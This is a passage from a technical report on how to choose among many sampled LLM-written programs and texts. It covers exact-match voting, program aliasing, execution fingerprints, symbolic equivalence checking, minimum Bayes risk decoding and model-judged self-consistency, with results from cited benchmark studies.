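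A constant rate of 0.95 is a simplification, because in real code some tokens are almost fully determined, while others, such as the name of a new variable, can vary widely. The result also depends heavily on the rate. At 0.99 per token, two 200-token programs are identical 13% of the time, so 64 of them would have about 270 matching pairs, which is more than enough for a vote. At the same rate, two 1,000-token programs are identical only 0.0043% of the time. Voting therefore works on somewhat longer texts when the model is more predictable, but it still fails when they are long enough.

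When all 64 programs are different, each has one vote, and breaking the tie at random is the same as picking a candidate at random. The accuracy is then Pass@1, and the share of the gap recovered is zero. A match between two programs doesn't help much. Under the 0.95 assumption, two 100-token programs are about 170 times as likely to be identical as two 200-token ones, so a pair that matches is probably short, and a program can be short because it leaves something out. Of the five programs at the start of this report, the shortest was the wrong one, which did not remove duplicates.

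Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) drew 64 candidates per question from ten model configurations for *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, a study of mixture-of-experts models (described below). On mathematics and GPQA questions, majority voting raised accuracy from 66.3% for a single sample to 73.6%. On LiveCodeBench, almost every program was a different string, even after clean-up, so nearly every group had one member, and the researchers left the majority-voting score blank. They also drew 16 patches from each of three models for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and again the groups shrank to single patches. By the arithmetic above, a fix of about ten tokens could still repeat often, but most patches are longer.

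### More samples don't solve it

Even with unlimited samples, a vote over exact program texts returns the most probable text, which can still be a wrong program when the model usually writes correct ones.

Suppose a model writes a correct program 60% of the time, but spreads this over 1,000 different texts with a probability of 0.06% each. One wrong program has a probability of 0.5%, and every other wrong program is rarer. With enough samples, that wrong program almost always gets the most votes, about eight times as many as any correct text.

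Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, use an established name for this effect, program aliasing: the model's probability is divided among programs that do the same thing. What a vote should count is the total probability of each behaviour $b$,

$$P(b \mid q) = \sum_{c \,\text{ behaves as }\, b} P(c \mid q)$$

where $c$ runs over program texts. This has the same form as the answer marginal, with programs in place of reasoning traces. With a numerical answer, deleting the trace does the adding, because what remains is the thing to count. Deleting the trace from a programming task leaves the program text, and there are still many texts for each behaviour. To add them up, we need a test of whether two texts behave the same.

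### Cleaning up the code

We can turn the counting question from the start of this report into a programming task. Given n, the program must return how many positive integers below n are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Here are three correct programs.

```python
# A
def count(n):
    return sum(1 for k in range(1, n) if k % 2 != 0 and k % 5 != 0)

# B
def count(limit):
    # skip multiples of 2 and 5
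    return sum(1 for x in range(1, limit)
               if x % 2 != 0 and x % 5 != 0)

# C
def count(n):
    m = n - 1
    return m - m // 2 - m // 5 + m // 10
```

A and B differ only in names, layout and a comment. Standard tools can remove these differences by parsing each program into a syntax tree, which records its structure, and renaming the variables in order of appearance. A and B would then be identical and count as votes for the same program.

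C uses a formula instead of a loop. It takes the number of integers below n, subtracts the multiples of 2 and of 5, and adds back the multiples of 10, which it has subtracted twice. Renaming the variables can't turn this into a loop. We could add a rule that recognizes this formula, but there are endless other ways to write the function, and each would need its own rule.

Software engineers classify such pairs into four types of clone, and *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) uses these types to describe how models copy their training data. Exact clones differ only in spacing, comments and layout. Renamed clones can also differ in names, types and literal values. Near-miss clones have added, deleted or changed statements. Semantic clones, such as A and C, do the same job with different code.

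This classification doesn't match what a vote needs. Changing the 5 in program A to a 3 produces a renamed clone that gives wrong answers, so the clean-up must not change literal values. Near-miss clones may also behave differently, as with the program that was close to a correct one but didn't remove duplicates.

Two programs can also share many words without sharing a structure. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, compared model-written programs that find the largest value in a list of mixed types, using JPlag, a plagiarism detector for code that largely ignores names and formatting. Two programs with the same structure but different variable names had a JPlag similarity of 1.00 and a word overlap of only 0.45. Another two that solved the task in different ways had a lower JPlag similarity, 0.68, but a higher word overlap, 0.56.

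They also found that reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct programs reduced the variety of the samples, as measured by JPlag, in 57.2% of 2,745 comparisons between a trained model and its original version on the same prompt. The average change was modest. Such training should make clean-up more effective for voting because the samples are more alike, but a vote gains little from samples that all make the same mistake.

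Clean-up is still worthwhile on short functions, although in the experiments in *Semantic Voting*, voting over syntax trees with standardized names scored about 2 to 3 percentage points below the best methods that run the programs. Longer programs can differ more in structure, and renaming doesn't remove those differences.

### Why no general test exists

The ideal solution, software that always determines correctly whether any two programs behave the same, cannot exist. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, covers yes-or-no questions about what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program.

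The reason is easiest to see with an example. Let `p` be any program that takes no input and only computes something, and build this function around it:

```python
def t(n):
    p()
    return count(n)
```

The function `t` runs a program `p` and then returns the same result as `count`. If `p` runs forever, `t` never returns anything, so `t` and `count` behave the same exactly when `p` finishes. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. For instance, `p` could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Comparing `t` with `count` would then settle Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that no such number exists.

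The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people and software can still compare many particular pairs. For example, the argument above about multiples of 10 proves that A and C agree for every positive n. It is often easy to show that two programs differ, since one input with different outputs is enough. Proving that they are the same is harder, because after any number of matching outputs the next input could still reveal a difference. Even if every program is certain to finish, the problem is coNP-hard, as *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) notes. No known method is therefore fast in all cases.

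Whether two programs are equivalent also depends on which inputs are allowed. For n = −1, program A returns 0 and program C returns −1, so they aren't equivalent on all inputs. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) defines two programs as equivalent if they give the same result on every input that the problem's stated limits allow. If the problem says that n is between 1 and 1,000, a computer can check this by trying all 1,000 values. If the problem states no limits, the definition covers every input, and A and C fall into different groups.

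Other researchers answer a weaker question. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) treats two functions as equivalent if they disagree on at most a small share of inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, which can be checked with high probability on a finite sample of inputs. In *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that compares the structure of two programs and looks for differences in behaviour through "surrogate execution", a substitute for running them. They place it between testing and formal proof, and don't claim that it can prove equivalence in general.

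### When there are several right answers

If we had a perfect test of equivalence, it would group all the programs that correctly count the integers below n, and voting would work as it does for numbers. But the test wouldn't help much with a research report, a summary or a software design, because two good outputs can differ in substance. Two engineers might propose different ways to store the same data, both of which would work well, and a perfect test would correctly put them in separate groups.

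Voting on designs can fail when the good candidates are spread over several designs. In the short-answer examples, the wrong votes were spread out in this way, so the correct answer could win with a minority of the votes. If a model produces each of five good designs 14% of the time and one bad design 30% of the time, 70% of its candidates are good, but a vote over many samples returns the bad one.

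Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, note that self-consistency needs a unique, closed-form answer, which summaries, creative writing and open-ended questions don't have. Menet and colleagues make the same assumption in theoretical work on code. They prove that taking the k most probable behaviours maximizes the chance of including a correct program among k choices if only one behaviour is correct.

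Many programming tasks don't quite satisfy this assumption. If the problem doesn't say what to do when n is negative, returning 0, returning −1 and raising an error are all acceptable. Launer and colleagues point out that valid programs that differ on a single edge case can leave a strict vote without a majority. Programming tasks therefore lie between arithmetic, where all the right answers are equal, and design, where they may have little in common.

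### Choosing the most similar candidate

Two programs that agree on 99 of 100 inputs are almost the same, but exact matching gives them no credit for it. The solution is to replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of similarity. We compare each candidate with all the others, add up the similarities, and return the candidate with the highest total:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N} G(c_i, c_j)$$

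Here $G(c_i, c_j)$ is higher when the two candidates are more alike. This rule is called minimum Bayes risk decoding because the candidate with the highest expected similarity is also the one with the lowest expected error, or risk. According to *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), researchers proposed it for speech recognition in 2000 and applied it to machine translation in 2004.

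*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that majority voting is a special case of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which returns the candidate with the highest total similarity $G$ to the sampled outputs. Let $G$ be 1 if two final answers are equal and 0 otherwise. Each candidate's total is the number of votes for its answer. For the five answers 40, 31, 40, 40 and 50, the totals are 3, 1, 3, 3 and 1, so MBR returns 40. If $G$ instead requires the whole outputs to match, MBR returns the most common complete text, and this form of voting fails for programs.

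A graded measure can find a winner even if no two outputs are equal. Say we ask a model five times to name three moons of Saturn, and let $G$ be the number of names that two lists share:

| Candidate | Names shared with the other four lists | Identical lists among the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, Rhea, Dione | 7 | 0 |
| Titan, Rhea, Europa | 6 | 0 |
| Titan, Dione, Mimas | 5 | 0 |
| Titan, Rhea, Iapetus | 6 | 0 |
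| Titan, Ganymede, Io | 4 | 0 |

An exact vote ends in a five-way tie. The similarity rule picks the first list, which is correct, and ranks the last list, which has two moons of Jupiter, lowest. But the second list is also wrong, because Europa orbits Jupiter, and it scores as high as the fourth list and higher than the third, both of which are correct. The rule favours typical answers, so a correct but unusual one scores poorly.

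*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the winner as the medoid, the sample closest to the centre of the others. Menet and colleagues connect this to exact matching for programs. They raise the share of test cases on which two programs agree to a power $s$ and use it as the similarity. Two programs that agree on 90% of the cases have a similarity of 0.9 for $s = 1$, about 0.35 for $s = 10$ and about 0.00003 for $s = 100$. As $s$ grows, only perfect agreement counts, and the rule becomes a strict vote over behaviours.

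Graded similarity is also useful when exact matches are rare. Among 64 programs of 200 tokens, we expect 0.07 exact matches, but all 2,016 pairs have some degree of similarity. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain assumptions the rule approaches the best possible choice at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, even when the number of possible texts is vastly larger than $n$. At that rate, halving the remaining shortfall takes about four times as many samples. "Best" here means best according to $G$, so a poor measure gives poor choices. Bertsch and colleagues cite a translation study in which a learned similarity score led to more mistakes in names and numbers because the score was not sensitive enough to them.

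Similarity can also be measured inside the model instead of from the text, as Chen, Yu and colleagues did with a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They recorded which experts the router chose, and with what weights, over the 16 tokens where each candidate's answer begins. Two candidates are similar if they used the same experts with similar weights. The selector returns the candidate that is most similar to its 10 nearest neighbours. It leaves out the rest because a candidate that is closest to everything on average can fall between two groups and belong to neither.

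On mathematics and GPQA, this selector scored 73.9%, against 73.6% for majority voting, which is well within the noise. On LiveCodeBench, where there was no vote to compare it with, it raised accuracy over a single sample from 50.8% to 60.5% for gpt-oss-20B and from 70.6% to 77.0% for gpt-oss-120B. It gained less than one point for the two Qwen3 models. Some of the improvement came from dropping candidates that never reached an answer. In a variant that read the marker at the end of the reasoning trace, dropping them accounted for 3.69 of the 5.46 points gained on code.

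On SWE-bench Verified, the selector gained 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points over a random choice among 16 patches. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it raised the share of problems solved from 49.2% to 51.4%. At least one of the 16 patches was correct for 69.8% of the problems, so the selector closed about 11% of the gap between random and perfect selection. It also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an API don't usually provide.

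The researchers then built sets of 16 candidates with a known number of correct ones. The selector did worse than picking at random when fewer than about 40% were correct, and better when more were. Like majority voting, it favors the largest group of similar candidates, whether or not that group is correct.

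## Can running the programs restore the vote?

Programs with different texts often do the same thing, and we can find out by running them on the same M test inputs. The list of outputs or errors that a program gives is its execution fingerprint. Suppose we run the five programs that look for the second-largest number on [3, 5, 5], [4, 1] and the empty list. Programs 1, 2, 3 and 5 all have the fingerprint (3, 1, `None`). Program 4, which doesn't remove duplicates, has (5, 1, `None`). Fingerprints are short and repeat, so we can count them the way we count numbers.

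The vote needs inputs but not the correct outputs, and Launer and colleagues note that a language model can reliably write the inputs itself.

### Three methods from 2022

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that drew up to a million programs for each contest problem but could submit only ten. It first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement. That removed about 99% of them, which could still leave thousands. A separate model, trained to generate test inputs, then wrote new ones, and AlphaCode clustered programs that produced the same outputs. It submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest cluster. The researchers suggested that this order worked best because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave the same.

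With 100,000 samples per problem, clustering raised the share of problems solved from 28.2% to 31.8% on one set and from 27.7% to 29.6% on another. With a smaller model and only 1,000 samples, it made no difference. This method is less strict than a majority vote because the correct cluster only has to be among the ten largest.

*Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) introduced MBR-Exec, which runs the candidate programs and returns the one whose outputs have the highest total similarity to those of the others. *CodeT* (2022) also has the model write tests, each with the output it expects. It groups the programs that pass the same tests and multiplies the size of each group by the number of tests it passes. A group of eight programs that passes 3 of 10 tests scores 24, and a group of four that passes 9 scores 36, so the smaller group wins. This helps when the most common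 behaviour is wrong and the model's tests reveal it. But if the model misreads the problem, its tests may contain the same error.

### Whole fingerprints or partial credit

A strict vote counts two programs as equal only if their whole fingerprints match. Suppose five programs return the following on three inputs:

| Program | Outputs | Other programs with the same fingerprint | Outputs shared with the other four |
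|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 2, 6, 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 1 | 0 | 4 |

The strict vote sees five different programs and ends in a tie. A soft vote adds up the agreement input by input. Three other programs also return 2 on the first input, two others return 5 on the second, and two others return 0 on the third, so program 1 scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and wins. This is a sensible choice if the others made separate slips, since programs 2, 3 and 4 each differ from program 1 on a single input. Launer and colleagues write the score as

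$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[o_{i,m} = o_{j,m}]$$

where $o_{i,m}$ is the output of candidate $i$ on input $m$.

Partial credit can also make a wrong program win. Suppose three correct programs return (1, 1, 1), and four wrong ones return (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 3). The strict vote picks the correct group, the only one with more than one member. The soft vote gives each correct program 7 points but (0, 0, 1) 9 points, because that program shares its first two outputs with the other wrong programs and its last with the correct ones.

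Menet and colleagues defend the soft score on statistical grounds. Suppose two programs agree on 90% of the inputs that a model might write, and we test them on ten of those inputs. The observed share of agreement will usually be near 90%. A strict comparison records only whether they agreed on all ten, which happens 35% of the time, so its result depends heavily on which inputs we drew. The signal-to-noise ratio, the squared average of a measurement divided by its variance, is 90 for the soft measure and about 0.54 for the strict one. Menet and colleagues prove that with M independent inputs the soft ratio is always at least M² times the strict one, and that the advantage grows as the programs become less alike.

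A steady measure of agreement still doesn't measure correctness, and their experimental results are more mixed than the theorem. They drew ten programs per task from gpt-oss-120b for 143 tasks with Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. A random program was right 42.0% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the strict version of MBR-Exec and 47.1% for the soft version. The soft version did help when they scored each program by the tests it passed, ignoring the other programs. The chosen program was then right 54.1% of the time, compared with 48.5% under a rule that gave credit only for passing an entire test suite.

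In these experiments, scoring programs by the model's own tests worked better than scoring them by agreement. However, the experiments recorded only whether a program passed or failed each test, so two programs that failed a test with different wrong outputs counted as agreeing. The comparison therefore understates how well voting on the outputs themselves would work.

### Voting on contest problems

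Launer and colleagues tested their soft vote, Functional Majority Voting, on LiveCodeBench v6 with 64 candidates per problem. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a single candidate was right 30.8% of the time, and the candidate chosen by the vote was right 41.2% of the time. At least one of the 64 was right on 48.9% of the problems. The vote therefore gained 10.4 of the 18.1 percentage points that perfect selection would have gained, or about 57%, without any further calls to a language model. With 32 candidates, its accuracy was already above 40%.

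The method ran the programs on the benchmark's own test inputs, which a real user wouldn't have, though without access to the expected outputs. The grader uses the same inputs, so any mistake that could make a program fail also appeared in its fingerprint. The method also discarded every program that crashed or ran out of time on any input, which was safe here because such a program would fail grading anyway. Launer and colleagues chose this setup to study the vote separately from the quality of the inputs, so the 57% is best read as the result with ideal inputs.

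Agreement is much less useful when correct programs are rare. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) applies a system called GenCluster to the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. The contest has six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem. GenCluster drew 5,000 programs from gpt-oss-120b for each subtask.

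To get test inputs, the system had the model write 100 programs that generate inputs and 100 that check whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. It kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it. It then ran the candidates on 100 such inputs and clustered those with identical outputs. The remaining question was which clusters to submit first, and the researchers compared several answers:

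| Order of submission | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Random programs, no clusters | 300.10 |
| Programs with the longest reasoning traces, no clusters | 277.36 |
| Largest cluster first | 299.87 |
| Clusters whose outputs were most common, input by input | 314.22 |
| Clusters with the most wins in a tournament | 446.75 |

Ranking the clusters by size was no better than submitting programs at random. The input-by-input count, which resembles the soft vote, gained 14 points, but even that may be chance, since these figures come from one pool of 5,000 programs per subtask. In the tournament, one program from each cluster played about ten matches, in which the language model read two programs and chose the better one. The tournament's score was enough for a gold medal.

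Samadi and colleagues attribute the vote's failure to the difficulty of the problems, for which models rarely write a correct program. Adding test inputs made the clusters purer but also split the candidates into more and smaller clusters, which are harder to rank.

Launer and colleagues ran GenCluster, which uses a tournament, on LiveCodeBench with 64 candidates from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. It raised accuracy from 37.7% for a single sample to 52.7%. Their own vote did as well or better, so the tournament wasn't necessary there.

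### The inputs matter more than the counting rule

*Semantic Voting* compares the counting rules under more realistic conditions, with inputs that a model writes. The study covers 18 configurations: three Gemini models, each at three levels of thinking, on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each configuration uses 50 candidates and 50 inputs per problem. The researchers compared three ways of using the results:

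- SemanticVote, a strict vote over fingerprints. A crash counts as one more kind of output, and so does a timeout after five seconds. The method prefers clusters without crashes or timeouts, and returns the shortest program from the largest such cluster.
- Weighted voting, which groups programs by their outputs and weights each vote by the share of inputs on which the program ran without an error.
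- MBR-Exec, in its soft form, which also counts it as agreement when two programs raise the same type of error.

None of the three was reliably better. SemanticVote scored from 0.79 points below to 0.61 points above weighted voting, and from 0.61 points below to 1.22 points above MBR-Exec. These differences were not statistically significant in any configuration.

The source of the inputs made a larger difference. The following are the percentages of correct answers for Gemini 3 Flash at its medium thinking level, on 142 problems from HumanEval+ and with 100 candidates each:

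| Source of the inputs | SemanticVote | Weighted voting | MBR-Exec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lists kinds of input, then writes values for each | 97.2 | 97.9 | 96.5 |
| Model writes values directly | 95.8 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| Random values of the right type | 89.4 | 89.4 | 88.7 |
| Only the examples in the problem | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 |

Changing the rule moves the result by at most 1.4 points, or two problems out of 142, while changing the inputs moves it by up to 11.3 points. Most of that larger effect comes from having a model write the inputs. Asking the model to name kinds of input first, such as "an empty list" or "a sorted list with duplicates", adds only a point or two. The number of inputs matters less than their variety. In a separate test with the same model, 5 inputs gave 95.1%, 10 gave 96.3%, and 30 or 50 gave 97.0%.

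The rules may not be interchangeable on harder problems. In these experiments, the candidates formed only 1.2 to 1.5 clusters per problem on average, and the largest cluster held 38 to 48 of the 50 programs. When nearly all candidates agree, any rule picks the same winner. The soft score should matter most when candidates are scattered over many fingerprints, which is consistent with the theorem of Menet and colleagues.

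One version of the vote scored only 39% to 77%, while the other three rules scored 91% to 99%. It discards any program that raises an error on even one input, then takes a strict vote among the rest. It does badly because model-written inputs sometimes break the rules of the problem. If one of the 50 inputs to a function that counts integers below n is the word "ten", every sensible program raises an error and is discarded. The vote then has no candidates left, or worse, a sloppy program that catches all errors and returns 0 wins.

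Launer and colleagues use the same filter, which did no harm on their clean inputs. With model-written inputs, their method should either count errors as outputs, as SemanticVote does, or check the inputs first, as GenCluster does.

The vote over syntax trees with standardized names, which never runs the programs, did surprisingly well by comparison:

| HumanEval+, percent correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | Gemini 3 Flash, medium | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, low |
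|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing vote | 75.0 | 65.9 | 51.8 |
| Syntax-tree vote | 95.7 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Best vote over executions | 98.8 | 96.3 | 92.7 |
| First candidate that parses | 97.0 | 96.3 | 90.9 |

The last row shows a baseline that returns the first sampled program with valid syntax. The syntax-tree vote never beat it. Across all 18 configurations, the best of the three execution-based rules scored between 1.4 points below the baseline and 2.4 points above it, averaging about half a point above. Running 50 candidates on 50 inputs each, or 2,500 runs per problem, therefore gave almost no improvement on these benchmarks. The candidates were already right more than 90% of the time, and the vote can only help on the few problems where they disagree.

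### Searching for an input that separates two programs

A vote over a fixed list of inputs can detect only the differences those inputs expose. Symbolic execution searches for differences directly. It runs a program with unknowns in place of values and collects the conditions under which the program takes each path. A solver then looks for values that meet the conditions and make two programs return different results. For programs 1 and 4 above, the solver could return the list [0, 0], on which program 1 returns `None` and program 4 returns 0.

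*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* bases a vote on this search. The method first discards candidates that fail the examples in the problem statement. It then uses CrossHair, a symbolic-execution tool for Python, to compare each remaining program with one representative of each existing group in turn. If CrossHair finds no separating input within about 15 seconds, the program joins that group. Otherwise, the method tries the next group, and a program that matches no group starts a new one. The method returns the representative of the largest group.

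One contest problem was to find the group of numbers with the largest product, and all ten candidate programs passed the published examples. CrossHair found that two of them disagree on [0, 0, −1], where one returns 0 and the other returns 1. After all the comparisons, the programs formed four groups, and the largest held seven programs, all correct.

The researchers tested seven models with ten candidates per problem. Averaged over the models, the percentages of correct answers were:

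| | One sample | CodeT | Symbolic grouping | Any of the ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.4 | 79.3 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (438 problems) | 56.5 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.4 |

Symbolic grouping recovered about 60% of the gap on both benchmarks, and CodeT about a third. But when the researchers skipped the check against the published examples, symbolic grouping's accuracy fell by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, to roughly CodeT's level. The number of problems on which the largest group was mostly wrong nearly doubled, from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench. This large effect makes sense because the published examples are the only evidence in the procedure that comes from outside the model.

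Mahmud, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles*, took one program from each of 14 models and used CrossHair to search for inputs on which each pair behaves differently. A pair's behavioural similarity is 1 if CrossHair finds no such input, 0.9 if it finds one, and so on down to 0 for ten or more. They averaged this with a measure of how similar the code looks, and returned the program with the highest total similarity to the others.

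The ensemble solved 90.2% of the problems in HumanEval, against 83.5% for its best member, GPT-4o. On 511 problems from LiveCodeBench, it solved 50.2%, against 43.4%. Using behaviour alone, it solved 89.6% and 47.9%. These models are old now, and the comparison is between 14 programs and one, so 14 programs from GPT-4o would have been a fairer baseline.

Mahmud and colleagues assume that different models don't make the same mistakes. They report that for 121 of the 164 HumanEval problems, at least two models wrote a correct program, and the ensemble was right on all of these. For another 28, only one model did, and the ensemble chose its program in 27 of them. In the remaining case, three models had made similar mistakes.

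That record doesn't fit their other figures. GPT-4o's 83.5% is 137 problems, so it must have solved at least 16 that no other model did. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 alone solved at least 14 others, which makes at least 30 problems that only one model solved. Unless the figures come from different runs, at least one of them is wrong.

### Where running the programs doesn't help

A fingerprint can't distinguish a popular mistake from a popular correct answer. In *Semantic Voting*, SemanticVote passed over a correct candidate 119 times. These errors fell on only 52 problems, 34 of which had errors in more than one configuration. In 88 of the 119 cases, a single greedy answer would have been right.

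Launer and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for programs that behaved like the vote's winner. Single-sample accuracy rose from 30.8% to 36.9%, but the share of problems with at least one correct program among 64 fell from 48.9% to 45.0%. Voting accuracy also fell slightly, from 41.2% to 40.5%. The researchers attribute the declines to substantial agreement among wrong programs, which the training reinforced.

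Test inputs that miss a boundary case have a similar effect. Program 4 is wrong only when the largest number appears more than once. If no test input has a repeated maximum, all five programs have the same fingerprint and the vote is unanimous. SemanticVote would then return the shortest of the five, program 4. Symbolic search reduces this risk, but it has a time limit. On pairs with at least one correct program, about 88% of symbolic grouping's decisions matched the benchmark's tests.

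Comparing outputs also assumes that a program's behaviour is a single value that depends only on its input. There are several common exceptions:

- A program may work by side effects. A function that saves a file or sorts a list in place often returns `None`, so every version has the same fingerprint unless the software also records the changes. The symbolic method does so for changes to its input objects.
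- A program may be random on purpose. A correct function that shuffles a list will disagree with itself on a second run. Fixing the random seed might help, but *Semantic Voting* doesn't test that.
- A problem may have several valid outputs. If the task is to find two positions in [1, 2, 3, 4] whose values add up to 5, the first and last positions are right, and so are the middle two. Correct programs that search in different orders will split the vote. The soft score still gives them credit for inputs that have only one valid output.
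- A program may be right but too slow. A linear search and a binary search return the same position in a sorted list, and only a very long list would separate them, through a timeout.

Running programs also can't supply what the user wants if the task description leaves it out. Menet and colleagues measured this by letting Qwen3-235B revise its programs over ten rounds, showing it results after each round from either the benchmark's real tests or tests the model had written. Final accuracy was higher with the real tests, by 30.7 points on hard tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks that use many libraries, and by 16.1 points on the Qiskit tasks. There was almost no difference on problems from the programming site LeetCode, which come with worked examples. When the Qiskit tasks included a description of the expected behaviour, with examples, the gain from the model's own tests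 rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

The same pattern appears when the model only selects a program. Using its own tests to choose among ten independent programs, Qwen3-235B recovered about 69% of the gap on the Qiskit tasks and 65% on LeetCode, but 42% on BigCodeBench.

Disagreement between fingerprints can at least serve as a warning. Near the end of the ten rounds, Menet and colleagues measured how often two of the model's programs behaved differently. The rate was 27.1% on BigCodeBench and 11.7% on the Qiskit tasks, a little below the 30.7 and 16.1 points lost by not having the real tests. A coding tool could compute this rate without knowing any correct answers, and ask the user to clarify the task when it is high.

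## Can a similarity score or a judging model replace exact matching?

Summaries and translations can't be run, and running a program isn't always practical. Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, point out that outside programming contests it is often hard to set up the environment a program needs and to isolate it safely. When running the outputs is impossible or impractical, a selector has to use their text or the probabilities the model computed while writing them.

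### Asking a model for the most consistent candidate

Universal Self-Consistency, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts all the candidates into a single prompt and asks the model to pick the one most consistent with the rest. Chen and colleagues expected judging agreement between answers to be easier for the model than judging whether an answer is correct. On mathematics problems, the method picked the same answer as majority voting more often than either method was correct.

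With eight candidates per question, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Task | Model | Random candidate | Universal Self-Consistency | Vote over answers or execution results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM 2-L | 82.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| MATH | PaLM 2-L | 28.0 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
| Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | gpt-3.5-turbo | 41.9 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| Data-science notebooks (ARCADE) | gpt-3.5-turbo | 26.8 | 30.1 | 29.8 to 30.3 |
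| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | PaLM 2-L | 62.9 | 67.7 | not applicable |

The method came within half a point of a real vote on every task that allows one, including two code tasks, where it did not run any code. Shuffling the candidates made little difference. But on GSM8K, accuracy fell when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that this was because the models handled long prompts poorly and counted imperfectly.

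Larger tests showed the same weakness. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) tested the method on HumanEval with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose from 66.0% for a single candidate to 70.0% with 8, then fell to 67.5% with 128, and 256 programs did not fit in the prompt. On MATH-500, where each candidate includes its working, Qwen3-8B could fit 8 candidates in its prompt but not 16. On news summaries, the chosen candidate scored slightly below a random one for both models.

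Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, drew ten candidates per question and checked how often the chosen one belonged to the largest group of equal answers. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, a random choice did so 64.2% of the time and Universal Self-Consistency 72.2%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 83.7% and 91.1%. These later studies all used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Today's best models may identify the majority more reliably, and they can read much longer prompts.

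A language model asked to pick the best candidate, rather than the most consistent one, can also do worse when it has more candidates to choose from. In *ModeX*, the judge picked a correct program for 70.1% of HumanEval problems when choosing among 4 candidates from a Qwen model, and for 65.2% when choosing among 16. A single candidate was correct 69.9% of the time.

### Counting shared words

Software can also measure how similar the candidates are and return the most central one, as in minimum Bayes risk decoding. Jain and colleagues illustrate why this might work with a task in which a function must remove from one string every character that appears in another. They consider three candidates:

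| Program | Returns a string | Skips the right characters | Agreements with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | 1 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 2 |

No two of these programs behave the same, so a strict vote ends in a tie. But two of the three return a string, two of the three skip the right characters, and only program 3, the correct one, does both. A candidate that has the most common value of every property always wins under this rule, because on each property it agrees with at least as many candidates as any rival does. If no candidate has them all, the rule can choose badly. Jain and colleagues construct a case where it prefers a candidate with no correct properties to one with a single correct property.

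In practice, nobody has a list of the relevant properties, so Jain and colleagues use shared words as a stand-in. Their unigram consistency score counts the distinct tokens that a candidate has in common with each of the others. On HumanEval, with 25 candidates from OpenAI's Codex model, choosing the candidate with the highest score gave an accuracy of 53.9%, compared with 43.5% for choosing one at random. A version that also used the model's token probabilities reached 56.8%.

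Agreement may not explain all of this gain. The score isn't corrected for length, so it favours programs with many different tokens. Jain and colleagues intended this as a defence against repetitive output. When they picked the medoid, the candidate closest to the centre of the others, accuracy was only 43.7%, about the same as a random choice. On MBPP, the medoid gave more of the gain, reaching 56.3%, compared with 58.0% for the score and 53.6% for a random choice.

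The gains were smaller for summaries and translations than for code. Jain and colleagues found that the highest- and lowest-ranked programs differed much more in their shared words than the highest- and lowest-ranked texts. A missing word is more informative about a program than about a sentence, because a sentence can usually be reworded without changing its meaning.

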